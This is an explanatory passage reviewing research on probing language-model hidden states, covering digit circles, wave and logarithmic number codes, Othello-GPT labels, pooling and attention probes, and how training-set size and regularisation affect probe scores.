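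Mistral 7B was also one of the models in which an MLP had done no better than a linear probe. The prompts and the range of numbers differed, but the circular probes found detail that the two earlier probes had not revealed. They used only two weighted sums per digit, so their advantage came from better matching how the model encodes digits rather than from being larger.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=", which it normally completes with the same number. At layer 3, they reversed the hidden state along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the point halfway round the circle and should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

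| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A close answer might have the changed digit off by one. Intervening with a linear probe for the whole value, adjusted to aim at a particular number, gave the exact result less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer in a specific way but do not fully control it. Levy and Geva suggest that the hidden state may hold a second representation, or that some information has already moved to other tokens by layer 3.

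### Four probes on the same sums

Levy and Geva used circular probes throughout and varied the base. Sun and colleagues used probes with different formulas on the same hidden states from Gemma 2 2B to predict the first digit of the model's answer.

| Probe | Output | Accuracy in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one output | One weighted sum, rounded | Low |
| Logistic | Ten weighted sums, highest wins | About 92% |
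| Circular | Angle from two weighted sums | About 92% |
| MLP, 512 hidden units | Ten scores, highest wins | About 92% |

The logistic probe is also linear, so the first probe's failure is not evidence that reading the digit requires a nonlinear probe. A circular code would explain why the logistic probe succeeds where the first fails, as in the two-digit example.

A plot of the hidden states along their main directions of variation supports the circular explanation. The digits overlapped at layer 15 but formed clusters in a rough circle at layer 25.

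But the circle may not fully explain the low score. In the two-digit example, rounding the prediction for a single digit gets at most two of the ten digits right. Sums of two three-digit numbers that stay below 1,000 begin only with the digits 2 to 9, and on a perfect circle with those eight digits, the same method would get four right. Noise could lower the score further, and so could overfitting, since the probe had only 560 training examples for Gemma's 2,304 activations per hidden state and a weak penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty might have helped the probe, but it could not have made a single weighted sum separate all the digits.

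The circular assumption also makes a probe less accurate when the data fit it less well. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on sums in written solutions to word problems. The logistic and MLP probes again reached about 92%, but the circular probe reached only about 85%. The linear probe with one output did poorly there too.

The dataset contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so new probes could be trained on the first digit of the correct sum instead of the model's answer. These probes also exceeded 90% accuracy. Either the hidden states contain the correct digit even when the model is about to write a wrong one, or the probes add the two numbers themselves.

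To test whether the probes could do the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained MLPs to read the digits of the two original numbers at layer 5. The MLPs identified the hundreds digits with 95% and 98% accuracy, the tens digits with 88% and nearly 100%, and the units digits with 95% and 100%. If the probes could add, they should therefore have been able to predict the sum at layer 5, but they predicted it well only in much later layers.

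This is good evidence that the probe doesn't do the whole sum itself, at least with 560 training examples. It could still do part of the addition, because later layers might hold a partial result or arrange the two numbers in a way that makes them easier to add. Sun and colleagues therefore favour a middle view, in which the probes refine incomplete and noisy information about the correct answer.

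### A probe for numbers outside its training set

Ten classes are enough for a digit, but a classifier with a separate class for each whole number would have only one example per class if it were trained on Llama 3's input embeddings. An input embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. It is the same wherever the token appears, and Llama 3 has one for each number from 0 to 999. An ordinary classifier trained without the embedding of 427 would have no example of the class 427, so it could not learn to choose it.

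Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four probes that can predict numbers absent from their training data. With x for the embedding, the probes are

linear: ŷ = a · x + b
log-linear: ŷ = exp(a · x + b) − 1
sinusoidal: scores = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)
binary: scores = (W_out B)ᵀ (W_in x)

The first two probes output one value, which the researchers round to the nearest whole number. The other two score each of the 1,000 numbers and choose the one with the highest score. Both use a matrix W_in to reduce the embedding to 100 values. One describes every number with a fixed table S of sine and cosine waves, and the other uses a fixed table B of binary digits, in which 5 is 101. The matrix W_out turns each description into 100 values as well. The probe multiplies these by the corresponding values from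 the embedding and adds the products to get the number's score.

This design lets the probe score a number it was not trained on, such as 427. The table already contains the waves for 427, and the probe learns how to combine waves by training on 426, 428 and other numbers. If the embeddings of all numbers follow the same waves, that combination should also work for 427.

The researchers tested the probe with 20-fold cross-validation, each time training it on 950 of the 1,000 numbers and holding out the other 50. For each held-out embedding, the probe chose among all 1,000 numbers, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

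Two controls tested whether the probe's design could produce a high score by itself. One replaced the embeddings with random vectors, and the other shuffled which number each real embedding belonged to. Accuracy was zero in both cases. The probe had the same waves and number of weights throughout, so its success on the real embeddings must come from how the model arranges them.

The sinusoidal probe read the numbers almost perfectly in most models of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and it consistently beat the other three designs. In Llama 3 1B, it read 996 of 1,000 numbers correctly, missing only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Most of the apparent imprecision in how models store numbers came from the earlier probes used to read them.

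Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the wave pattern affects the model's arithmetic. They adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on calculations involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This suggests that the wave pattern helps the model calculate, though the test covered only four numbers.

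OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, and its embeddings showed little sign of waves. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A number enters the model only through its embedding, so the embeddings must differ enough from one another to allow nearly perfect arithmetic. The probe's low score is therefore a false negative if taken to mean the model lacks the numbers.

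The probe's failure on OLMo 2 32B could have two causes. The model's number embeddings may follow another regular pattern, which a different probe could read. Or they may be partly arbitrary, and later layers may have learned what each one stands for. In that case, no probe could read a number left out of the probe's training, because the other numbers' embeddings would contain no rule that also applied to it. The model could still use that number, since its own training covered all 1,000.

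### Learned waves and longer numbers

In a follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) made the frequency, height and starting point of each wave adjustable during training. They also probed hidden states instead of input embeddings, using ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Across six models, the fixed and adjustable wave probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most tests. The first and last layers were the hardest to read. The researchers left out models with more than 30 billion weights because of hardware limits, so they did not test whether adjustable waves could read numbers from OLMo 2 32B.

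The choice of method also changed the conclusion about longer numbers. Llama 3 splits a number of more than three digits into several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier tokens from the hidden state of the last one. The wave probe recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

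They compared it with TunedLens, a general tool that uses a linear map to translate intermediate hidden states into the model's scores for each token. TunedLens recovered number pieces at most two tokens back, with only about 50% accuracy. A researcher who relied on TunedLens would have concluded that the last token carries little information about the rest of a long number.

The adjustable probe identified six of the seven days of the week in every model, and 11 of the 12 months. It missed only Monday and January, the first items in each list. When the researchers reversed the order, it missed Sunday and December instead. The errors followed the label zero rather than any particular day or month, which suggests that the probe itself has trouble with that label.

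### Why visible waves are not enough

A wave probe works when activations rise and fall in a regular pattern as the number increases, repeating after a fixed increase called the period. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so its sine and cosine together form the circle for the units digit. Waves with periods of 2 and 5 can also be combined to give that digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

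A wave with a period of 100 is similar but not identical to a circle for the tens digit. The numbers 40 and 49 share a point on the digit circle but are 32 degrees apart on the wave, where 49 and 50 are less than 4 degrees apart. A probe for the tens digit can still read such a wave, but small errors would make it misread numbers that end in 0 or 9.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searched for waves in the hidden states of a Llama model as it added numbers from 1 to 199. For each period up to 150, the paper trained one linear probe to predict the sine of the sum and another to predict the cosine. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out from about layer 15 on, and 50 and 100 also had high R². *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found largely the same periods before and after additional training, which mainly strengthened the existing peaks.

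Researchers can also use Fourier analysis to look for waves without training a probe. It breaks a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. But a strong wave at a period of 10 does not guarantee that a probe can read the last digit.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear classifier may be unable to read a number's last digit from its embedding even when the embeddings contain waves that repeat every ten numbers. The strength of these waves depends on how far apart the average embeddings are for numbers ending in 0, in 1 and so on, but not on how widely the embeddings vary within each of these groups. Suppose one activation equals the number, from 0 to 999. Its average is 498 for numbers ending in 3 and 499 for those ending in 4. But each group is spread over almost the whole range, so no linear classifier can get more than 10.9% of the last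 digits right from this activation.

The same thing happened in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs with up to about 320 million weights on the same text. A linear probe read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with about 87% accuracy. The probe did no better than guessing for an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had more wave strength at a period of 10 than the transformer. When they added connections that let information skip past layers, the digit became partly readable.

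Their results for other remainders show that a linear probe can fail on a quantity that the embedding determines. In Llama 3 8B, linear probes identified the remainder after division by 10 perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the remainder after division by 7. The model's embeddings are not arranged so that a weighted sum can separate the seven classes. In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, the same type of probe identified that remainder with about 87% accuracy.

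### Logarithms, lines and digits

If these probes all work on similar models, it is unclear which code the models use. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the distances between hidden states for consecutive numbers shrink as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale. The pattern appeared in principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most, but not with a method that looked for directions related to the number's value. The paper suggests that linear probes may hide uneven spacing because they also look for directions related to the value.

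In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of numbers were and found a mixture of codes. The answers depended both on the distance between the values on a logarithmic scale and on how many digits would have to change to turn one number into the other. A model must sometimes treat 911 as a quantity and sometimes as a string of digits.

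In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to reconcile these findings. His main tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences. He averaged the hidden states for each number and measured the distance between every pair of averages. He then compared three formulas for that distance, based on the difference between the numbers, the difference between their logarithms, and an adjustable power of each number.

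The logarithmic formula fitted better than the plain difference in all 16 of the later layers Cacioli had chosen in advance. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, against 14% to 32% for the plain difference. He concluded that the overall arrangement is logarithmic, and that linear probes succeed because the compression is smooth enough for a straight line to approximate it locally.

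Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on logarithms throughout. Cacioli describes them as having found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, so part of the conflict he set out to resolve did not exist. The word "linear" in their paper's title refers to the probe's weighted sum. A weighted sum that predicts a logarithm is what we would expect if the models space numbers logarithmically.

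His evidence against digit codes is weaker than his evidence for logarithmic spacing. All but one of his numbers above 10 end in 0, so the experiment could hardly detect a circle for the units digit. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits, but the number of digits measures only a number's length, not which digits it contains. He planned to test for waves only if the three formulas fitted badly. They fitted well enough that he never ran the test, although a good overall fit does not rule out smaller waves.

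He also changed hidden states along the direction that best predicted the logarithm. At layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the probability of the model's choice between two quantities by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift was only 0.1 points. This direction is uncertain, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways.

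A logarithmic code would have difficulty keeping large numbers apart, because on a logarithmic scale the distance between 1 and 2 is about 700 times the distance between 999 and 1,000. Cacioli's follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), measured how much the hidden state for a number varies between sentences. Along the main direction of size in Llama 3 8B, this variation shrank only by a factor of about four from 1 to 1,000, far too little to make up for the closer spacing. Exact arithmetic on large numbers therefore needs information beyond this one direction, which digit circles could provide.

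The same hidden state can contain both codes. Kadlčík and colleagues cite work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found a combination of a line and circles that resembles a helix. Long waves can also look like lines. If a wave has a period of 400, the numbers 0 to 99 cover a quarter of it, and a weighted sum of its sine and cosine predicts them with an R² of about 0.999. A linear probe would then read the approximate value while circular probes read the digits, and the success of one would not be evidence that the other code is absent.

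*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model must keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. After the first layer, a linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count lay on a curve.

The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 nevertheless formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of its variation. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. On a single line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a very wide range. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the activations very large.

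The researchers also trained a probe with a separate score for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. If the counts were evenly distributed, the linear probe's R² would correspond to almost the same error, so the probes' accuracy did not reveal the curve. The evidence for the curve came from the arrangement of the hidden states and from an experiment. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state in those six directions with the average for another count, the model changed where it would break the line.

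## Wrong target, wrong place or too little data

The digit and wave probes worked because their outputs suited the way the models store numbers. But a probe of a suitable form can still fail if its labels record the wrong quantity, it reads the wrong hidden state, or it has too few training examples.

### The colour of a disc in Othello

The board game Othello provides a well-known example of a badly chosen target. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move, giving it only the lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

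To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of the squares in every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

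In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels, which recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Error in Li and colleagues | Error in Nanda and colleagues |
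|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

The errors of 20% to 25% suggest that the linear probes trained on black and white labels learned which squares were occupied but almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or 23.5% of all squares.

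Two boards with a black disc on the same square show why the labels mattered. Suppose one activation, *a*, is +1 when the disc on that square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another activation, *b*, is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| | Player to move | a | b | a · b | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black | Mine |
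| Board 2 | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black | Yours |

With a white disc, *a* would be −1 on board 1 and +1 on board 2. If it is each player's turn equally often, *a* and *b* both average zero over black discs and over white discs. The theorem in the LEACE paper then implies that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy cannot do better than a constant guess at the colour. An MLP can compute the product a · b, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. With the new labels, *a* alone gives the answer.

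The hidden states are the same whichever labels the researcher uses, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between labels for a disc's colour and labels for whether it belongs to the current player. The second kind fits the model better because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that drew only on one player's moves.

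To test whether the model uses these directions, they added them to its hidden states, for example to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. The model then made 0.10 errors on average in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when its hidden states were left unchanged.

Later work supports the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels were 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% in the later layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that such probes used and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so the new probes found no second copy of the board, though an MLP probe might have found one.

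Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. A researcher makes a similar choice of target when deciding whether to probe for a number or its logarithm.

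### Subtracting two sizes or reading a comparison

The choice of target also matters when probing for which of two numbers is larger. Yuchi and colleagues gave seven language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", always with one number in scientific notation. They tried three ways of finding the answer in the models' hidden states.

One method was to read the logarithm of each number at its last token and subtract one from the other. This became less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%.

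Another method was to train a linear classifier on the last token of the whole question to choose the larger number directly. The classifier also did worse on close numbers, but it generally did better than subtraction, and much better in four of the seven models. A researcher who had only used subtraction would have concluded that these models cannot tell close numbers apart.

Subtracting one probe reading from another can fail even when the probe for each number has a very high R². For Mistral 7B, R² was above 0.998, but with numbers of two to nine digits, an R² of 0.998 would leave a typical error of about 27% in each reading. The difference between two readings contains both errors, so its typical error would be about 40%, far more than a 15% gap between the numbers.

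Random error may not be the only cause, because Mistral's median error was just 2.3%. Probes trained on one notation read the other poorly, with R² of 0.56 and 0.34. Since every question mixed the two notations, the probe may have misread the two numbers in different ways.

The classifier differed from subtraction in both its target and the token it read. The third method, a linear probe for the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, helps separate the effects of these two changes. It predicted the same quantity as subtraction, but from the last token of the question. In every model it was more accurate than subtraction at all ratios, so reading from a token that comes after both numbers helped.

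In the four models with the strongest classifiers, the classifier also clearly beat the ratio probe, although both read the same token. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these models compare the numbers themselves. If so, a probe for the ratio's size misses some of what the model has computed about which number is larger.

### Synthetic questions and scientific papers

The R² of 0.998 came from questions with fixed wording. When Yuchi and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on numbers in scientific papers, R² was only 0.51. They suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, and that the model may store numbers with different roles in different subspaces (sets of directions), which a single linear probe cannot read together. They propose testing a small neural network or several linear probes, but have not yet done so.

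The errors partly fit this explanation. Half of the predictions for scientific papers were within about 19% of the true number. If the numbers typically vary by a factor of ten around their average on a log scale, an R² of 0.51 would mean a typical error of a factor of five. Half the errors were much smaller than that, so a minority of very large errors must account for most of the lost R². Those errors could come from numbers in roles that the model stores differently.

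Too little training data could also explain the failure. The probe for scientific papers had 4,000 training examples, fewer than the 4,096 activations in each of Mistral's hidden states. The synthetic training set had 8,000 questions with two numbers each. Training on more numbers from papers would be a simple way to test whether the linear probe itself was at fault.

New data can also lower a probe's score by making the target harder to predict from any source. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On studies with relatively more measurement noise, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best R² possible from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the hidden states still captured a similar share of the available information. A harder target cannot explain the result for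 scientific papers, because the numbers are written in the text and the best possible R² is 1.

### Which layer to read

Different quantities become readable in different layers. In the models that Yuchi and colleagues studied, linear probes could read a number's size well only after several layers, and could read the comparison between two numbers only in later layers.

A quantity can also become harder to read in a model's final layers. *PR-OPD* (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of two kinds of extra context a small Qwen model had received. The probes were 79.4% accurate at layer 14 and 70.1% accurate at the final layer. Probes that used only the model's output probabilities were about 50% to 52% accurate, so a study of the output alone would have found almost no sign of which context the model had received.

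*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identified the input token most accurately in the earliest layers. Accuracy then fell, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end of the network.

The usual solution is to train a probe on every layer and choose the best one using data outside the final test. Otherwise the reported score will tend to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* found a broad plateau in probe scores across the upper middle layers, with a peak at layer 23. Its probes read layers 23 and 24 together, because adding a third layer improved the results by less than the measurement uncertainty. Neighbouring layers often hold much the same information, although Piskorz and colleagues did get better results by joining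 several.

### Last token, average or maximum

A number's last token is a natural place to probe for its value, because the model has processed all the digits by then. The choice of token is less obvious for a property of a whole passage, such as its tone, so researchers often use pooling, which combines the hidden states of many tokens into one vector.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three common pooling rules. Last-token pooling uses only the final hidden state. Mean pooling averages each activation over all tokens, and max pooling takes its highest value. Suppose an activation is 8 at one token and 0 at the other 399. The mean is 0.02 and the maximum is 8, while last-token pooling gives 0 unless the signal is at the final token. Max pooling preserves such rare signals, but a single outlier can distort the result.

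None of these rules is always best. When the paper used them to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text, the last token worked best for environmental topics and max pooling worked best for the other two.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three language models. The differences between rules were small on average but bigger on some tasks. It compared the rules by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

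| Pooling rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical (the best rule) | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token is useless here because it cannot draw on later tokens. The other averages are close partly because six concepts were so easy that most rules did well. On concepts of medium difficulty, the hierarchical rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token. The method of computing a concept's direction from the training passages mattered even more, and the best and worst methods differed by about 0.15 on average.

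For five concepts, including hedging and negation, no rule worked. Agarwal attributes this to a limit in what the chosen layers represent. But several of these concepts had average scores of about 0.39 to 0.41, and if the information were missing, the scores should be near 0.5.

These low scores may come from how the data were built and divided into training and test sets. For all five concepts, the passages without the concept were rewritten copies of the passages with it. If a passage is in the training set and its near-identical copy is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the passage will give the copy the wrong label. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models lack these concepts.

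A probe can also fail if the researcher trains it on one token and applies it to others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) computed a direction from last tokens and then used it to score every token in a text. The maximum of these scores worked worse than the last token's score alone. As the paper notes, this shows only that the direction does not transfer to other tokens. A direction computed from all tokens might have worked better.

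### Probes that learn where to look

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of using a fixed pooling rule. With one attention head, its output is

output = sum over tokens of α_t · (v · h_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state of token t, v is a learned list of weights, and α_t is the share of attention the token receives. The shares add up to 1 and depend on the tokens' hidden states and positions. A probe with several heads adds up one such sum per head.

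EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models. Mean probes usually beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets, MOSAIC, but last-token probes usually did better on another, Neurons In A Haystack. A researcher who used only mean probes or only last-token probes would have underestimated how much information the models contained on one of the collections.

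On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads were mostly more accurate than mean probes, but results with one head were mixed. On Neurons In A Haystack, attention probes beat mean probes but were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by giving all its attention to the final token, so there is always an attention probe at least as good as the last-token probe, but training did not reliably produce one.

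The comparison also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a probe's weights. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with AdamW, but mean probes did better with LBFGS. The eight-head probes beat every mean probe trained with AdamW but only most of those trained with LBFGS. If EleutherAI had used AdamW throughout, some of the apparent advantage of attention over mean pooling would have come from the optimiser.

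*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that when one class was much rarer than the other, attention probes were consistently less accurate than linear probes with mean pooling, a simple average over tokens. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to read them, and a rare class gives it few examples to learn from. Balancing the classes brought its accuracy close to that of mean pooling on short texts but not on long ones. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary hidden states, without the paper's special transformation.

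### How a small training set lowers R²

Even a linear probe needs enough data to learn its weights. The effect of having too little is easiest to calculate for ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the lowest squared error on the training examples, without regularisation.

Suppose that the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Suppose also that the value is a weighted sum of the activations plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². If there are d activations and n training examples, with n larger than d + 1, the expected squared error on a new example is

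σ² · (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

The 1 stands for the noise, which no probe can predict, and the rest comes from errors in the learned weights. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof, which starts from the covariance of those errors, σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of training hidden states. Averaged over random training sets, these errors add σ² / (n − d − 1) to the squared error for each of the d weights.

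For a hidden state with 4,096 activations and 4,500 training examples, the factor is 1 + 4,096 / 403, or about 11.2, so the unexplained variance is about 11 times as large as it would be with unlimited data. If the best linear probe has an R² of 0.95, it leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. The trained probe leaves about 56% unexplained, so its R² is about 0.44. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

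| R² of the best linear probe | With 4,500 examples | With 9,000 examples | With 45,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.989 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.945 |
| 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | −1.23 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

A probe trained on 4,500 examples appears to find nothing unless the best possible linear probe has an R² above about 0.91. Doubling the number of examples removes most of the problem. If the value is an exact weighted sum of the activations, there is no noise to multiply, and 4,500 examples are enough.

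Real hidden states are not Gaussian, but *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case, so other distributions are unlikely to make the extra error much smaller. The assumption that the noise is independent may matter more. In a real model, the part of a value that a linear probe misses may be a nonlinear function of the hidden state, in which case the formula is only approximate.

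### A number that seemed to fade

The sizes of 4,096 and 4,500 come from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B*, the number-series study mentioned earlier, which used ordinary least squares. The model had to add an earlier difference to the last number. R² for the difference was above 0.8 after the seventh layer, but R² for the last number declined after layer 8. The paper suggests that the last number becomes entangled with contextual information.

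Too little data cannot be the whole explanation. The probes read the difference well with the same number of examples, and by the formula an R² of 0.8 would require the best linear probe to have an R² of about 0.98. The sample size was also the same in every layer, so it could not produce a downward trend by itself. A real change in the hidden states probably contributes to the trend. Llama 3.1 has a single token for each number in these series, and the study of lexicality also found that token identity is easiest to read in early layers.

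But the small sample could make a slight change look dramatic. If the R² of the best linear probe fell from 0.98 to 0.93, the measured R² would fall from about 0.78 to 0.22. On a graph of the measured values, the number would seem to be disappearing, although a linear probe could still read most of it. Repeating the test with 45,000 examples, or with regularisation, would show how large the change is.

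Another experiment in the paper suggests that the model still uses the last number's token. It measured how much each token contributed to the prediction through attention, and this token was among the top five. The declining R² is therefore evidence that the number becomes harder to read with this probe, not that the model loses it.

The paper's controls raise a similar problem. The figure caption describes them as probes trained on shuffled labels, but the text describes probes trained to read each quantity at the other quantity's token. The probe for the earlier difference had a negative R² at the last number's token, and the paper concludes that the difference is stored only at its own token. But by the formula, a linear probe with this much data could have a negative R² even if the best linear probe had an R² of 0.9, so the result does not rule out a readable copy at the later token.

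### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation reduces the error from a small training set. Ridge regression, a common form, adds a penalty for large weights:

loss = sum of squared errors + λ · (sum of squared weights)

If λ is too large, it keeps the probe from learning real patterns, not just accidental ones. The best λ depends on the size of the activations. If the activations double, the weights can be half as large, and the same λ penalises them only a quarter as much. A fixed λ can therefore suit one layer and not another, which could create a trend across layers that has nothing to do with the information they hold.

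In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning helps linear classifiers. They rescaled every activation to the same spread and chose the penalty strength λ separately for each model, layer and concept, using examples outside the training and test sets. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the tuned probes were on average 3.1 percentage points more accurate at the best layer than probes with a fixed penalty. The gain varied widely. With Llama 3.1 70B, tuning didn't help on an easy dataset about cities, where both kinds of probe were 99.9% accurate, but it raised accuracy on a hate speech dataset from 72.6% to 79.0%.

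Yuchi and colleagues used ridge regression with the penalty strength λ fixed at 1. Without a penalty, their probe for scientific papers could have fitted all 4,000 training numbers exactly and still predicted new ones badly. The penalty prevents this, but tuning λ might have raised the probe's R² above 0.51.

A researcher can also reduce the number of activations before training. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used principal component analysis to compress 10,752 activations from three tokens into 128 numbers. A probe on 128 numbers needs far fewer examples, but at layer 22 those numbers kept only 52.7% of the variation in the hidden states. Even the best probe would miss a value stored in the discarded part.

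Early stopping also limits overfitting. The researcher checks the probe on separate validation examples during training and stops when its score no longer improves, which gives the weights less time to adapt to noise. Nanda and colleagues stopped after ten checks without improvement, and their linear probes needed about 100,000 examples to reach that point. If training stops too soon, the probe will miss information that it could have learned to read.

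### How many examples are enough

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate how many training examples a classifier probe needs. They used a result from learning theory that limits how far a trained probe's accuracy can fall below that of the best probe in its family. They concluded that about 40,000 training examples would keep this gap below 5 percentage points for a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs.

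The figure of 40,000 examples depends on a mistake in counting the possible probes. Each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, and the paper multiplies these two numbers. But the weights can vary independently, so the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097. With this correction, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. That is a guarantee for the worst case, and real probes often need far fewer, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 40,000 are enough.

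The paper's experiments do not depend on the formula. One compared how accurately linear probes could tell whether a sentence was in the past or present tense from two sources of word vectors, BERT and the older GloVe. The probe on BERT was more accurate. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference reliably, but 4,096, with 16,384 for training, was enough. With fewer examples, a researcher could easily have found no significant difference.

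## What must be shown before saying that a model does not represent a quantity

How strongly a failed probe counts against a value depends on the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of present values that it detects. Suppose a researcher again starts with even odds that the value is present, but the probe now seems to succeed in 5% of cases where the value is absent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the value is present after the probe fails:

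P(present | failure) = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + 0.95)

Here s is the sensitivity. A quantity counts as "present" only if it is in a form that later layers could easily use. Without this restriction, almost any quantity the prompt determines would count as present, because the last hidden state almost always determines it too.

| Sensitivity | Probability that the value is present after a failure |
|---|---|
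| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% |

In the last row the probe succeeds equally often with and without the value, so its failure carries no information.

A low rate of false positives does not guarantee high sensitivity. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. The researcher builds a baseline by splitting reference data on a surface feature of the text. The method detected 82.5% of planted effects when this feature was well chosen and 45% when it was poorly chosen, with false positives still at or below 5%. By the formula, if the method detects nothing, the probability that an effect is present is 16% with the well-chosen feature and 37% with the poorly chosen one.

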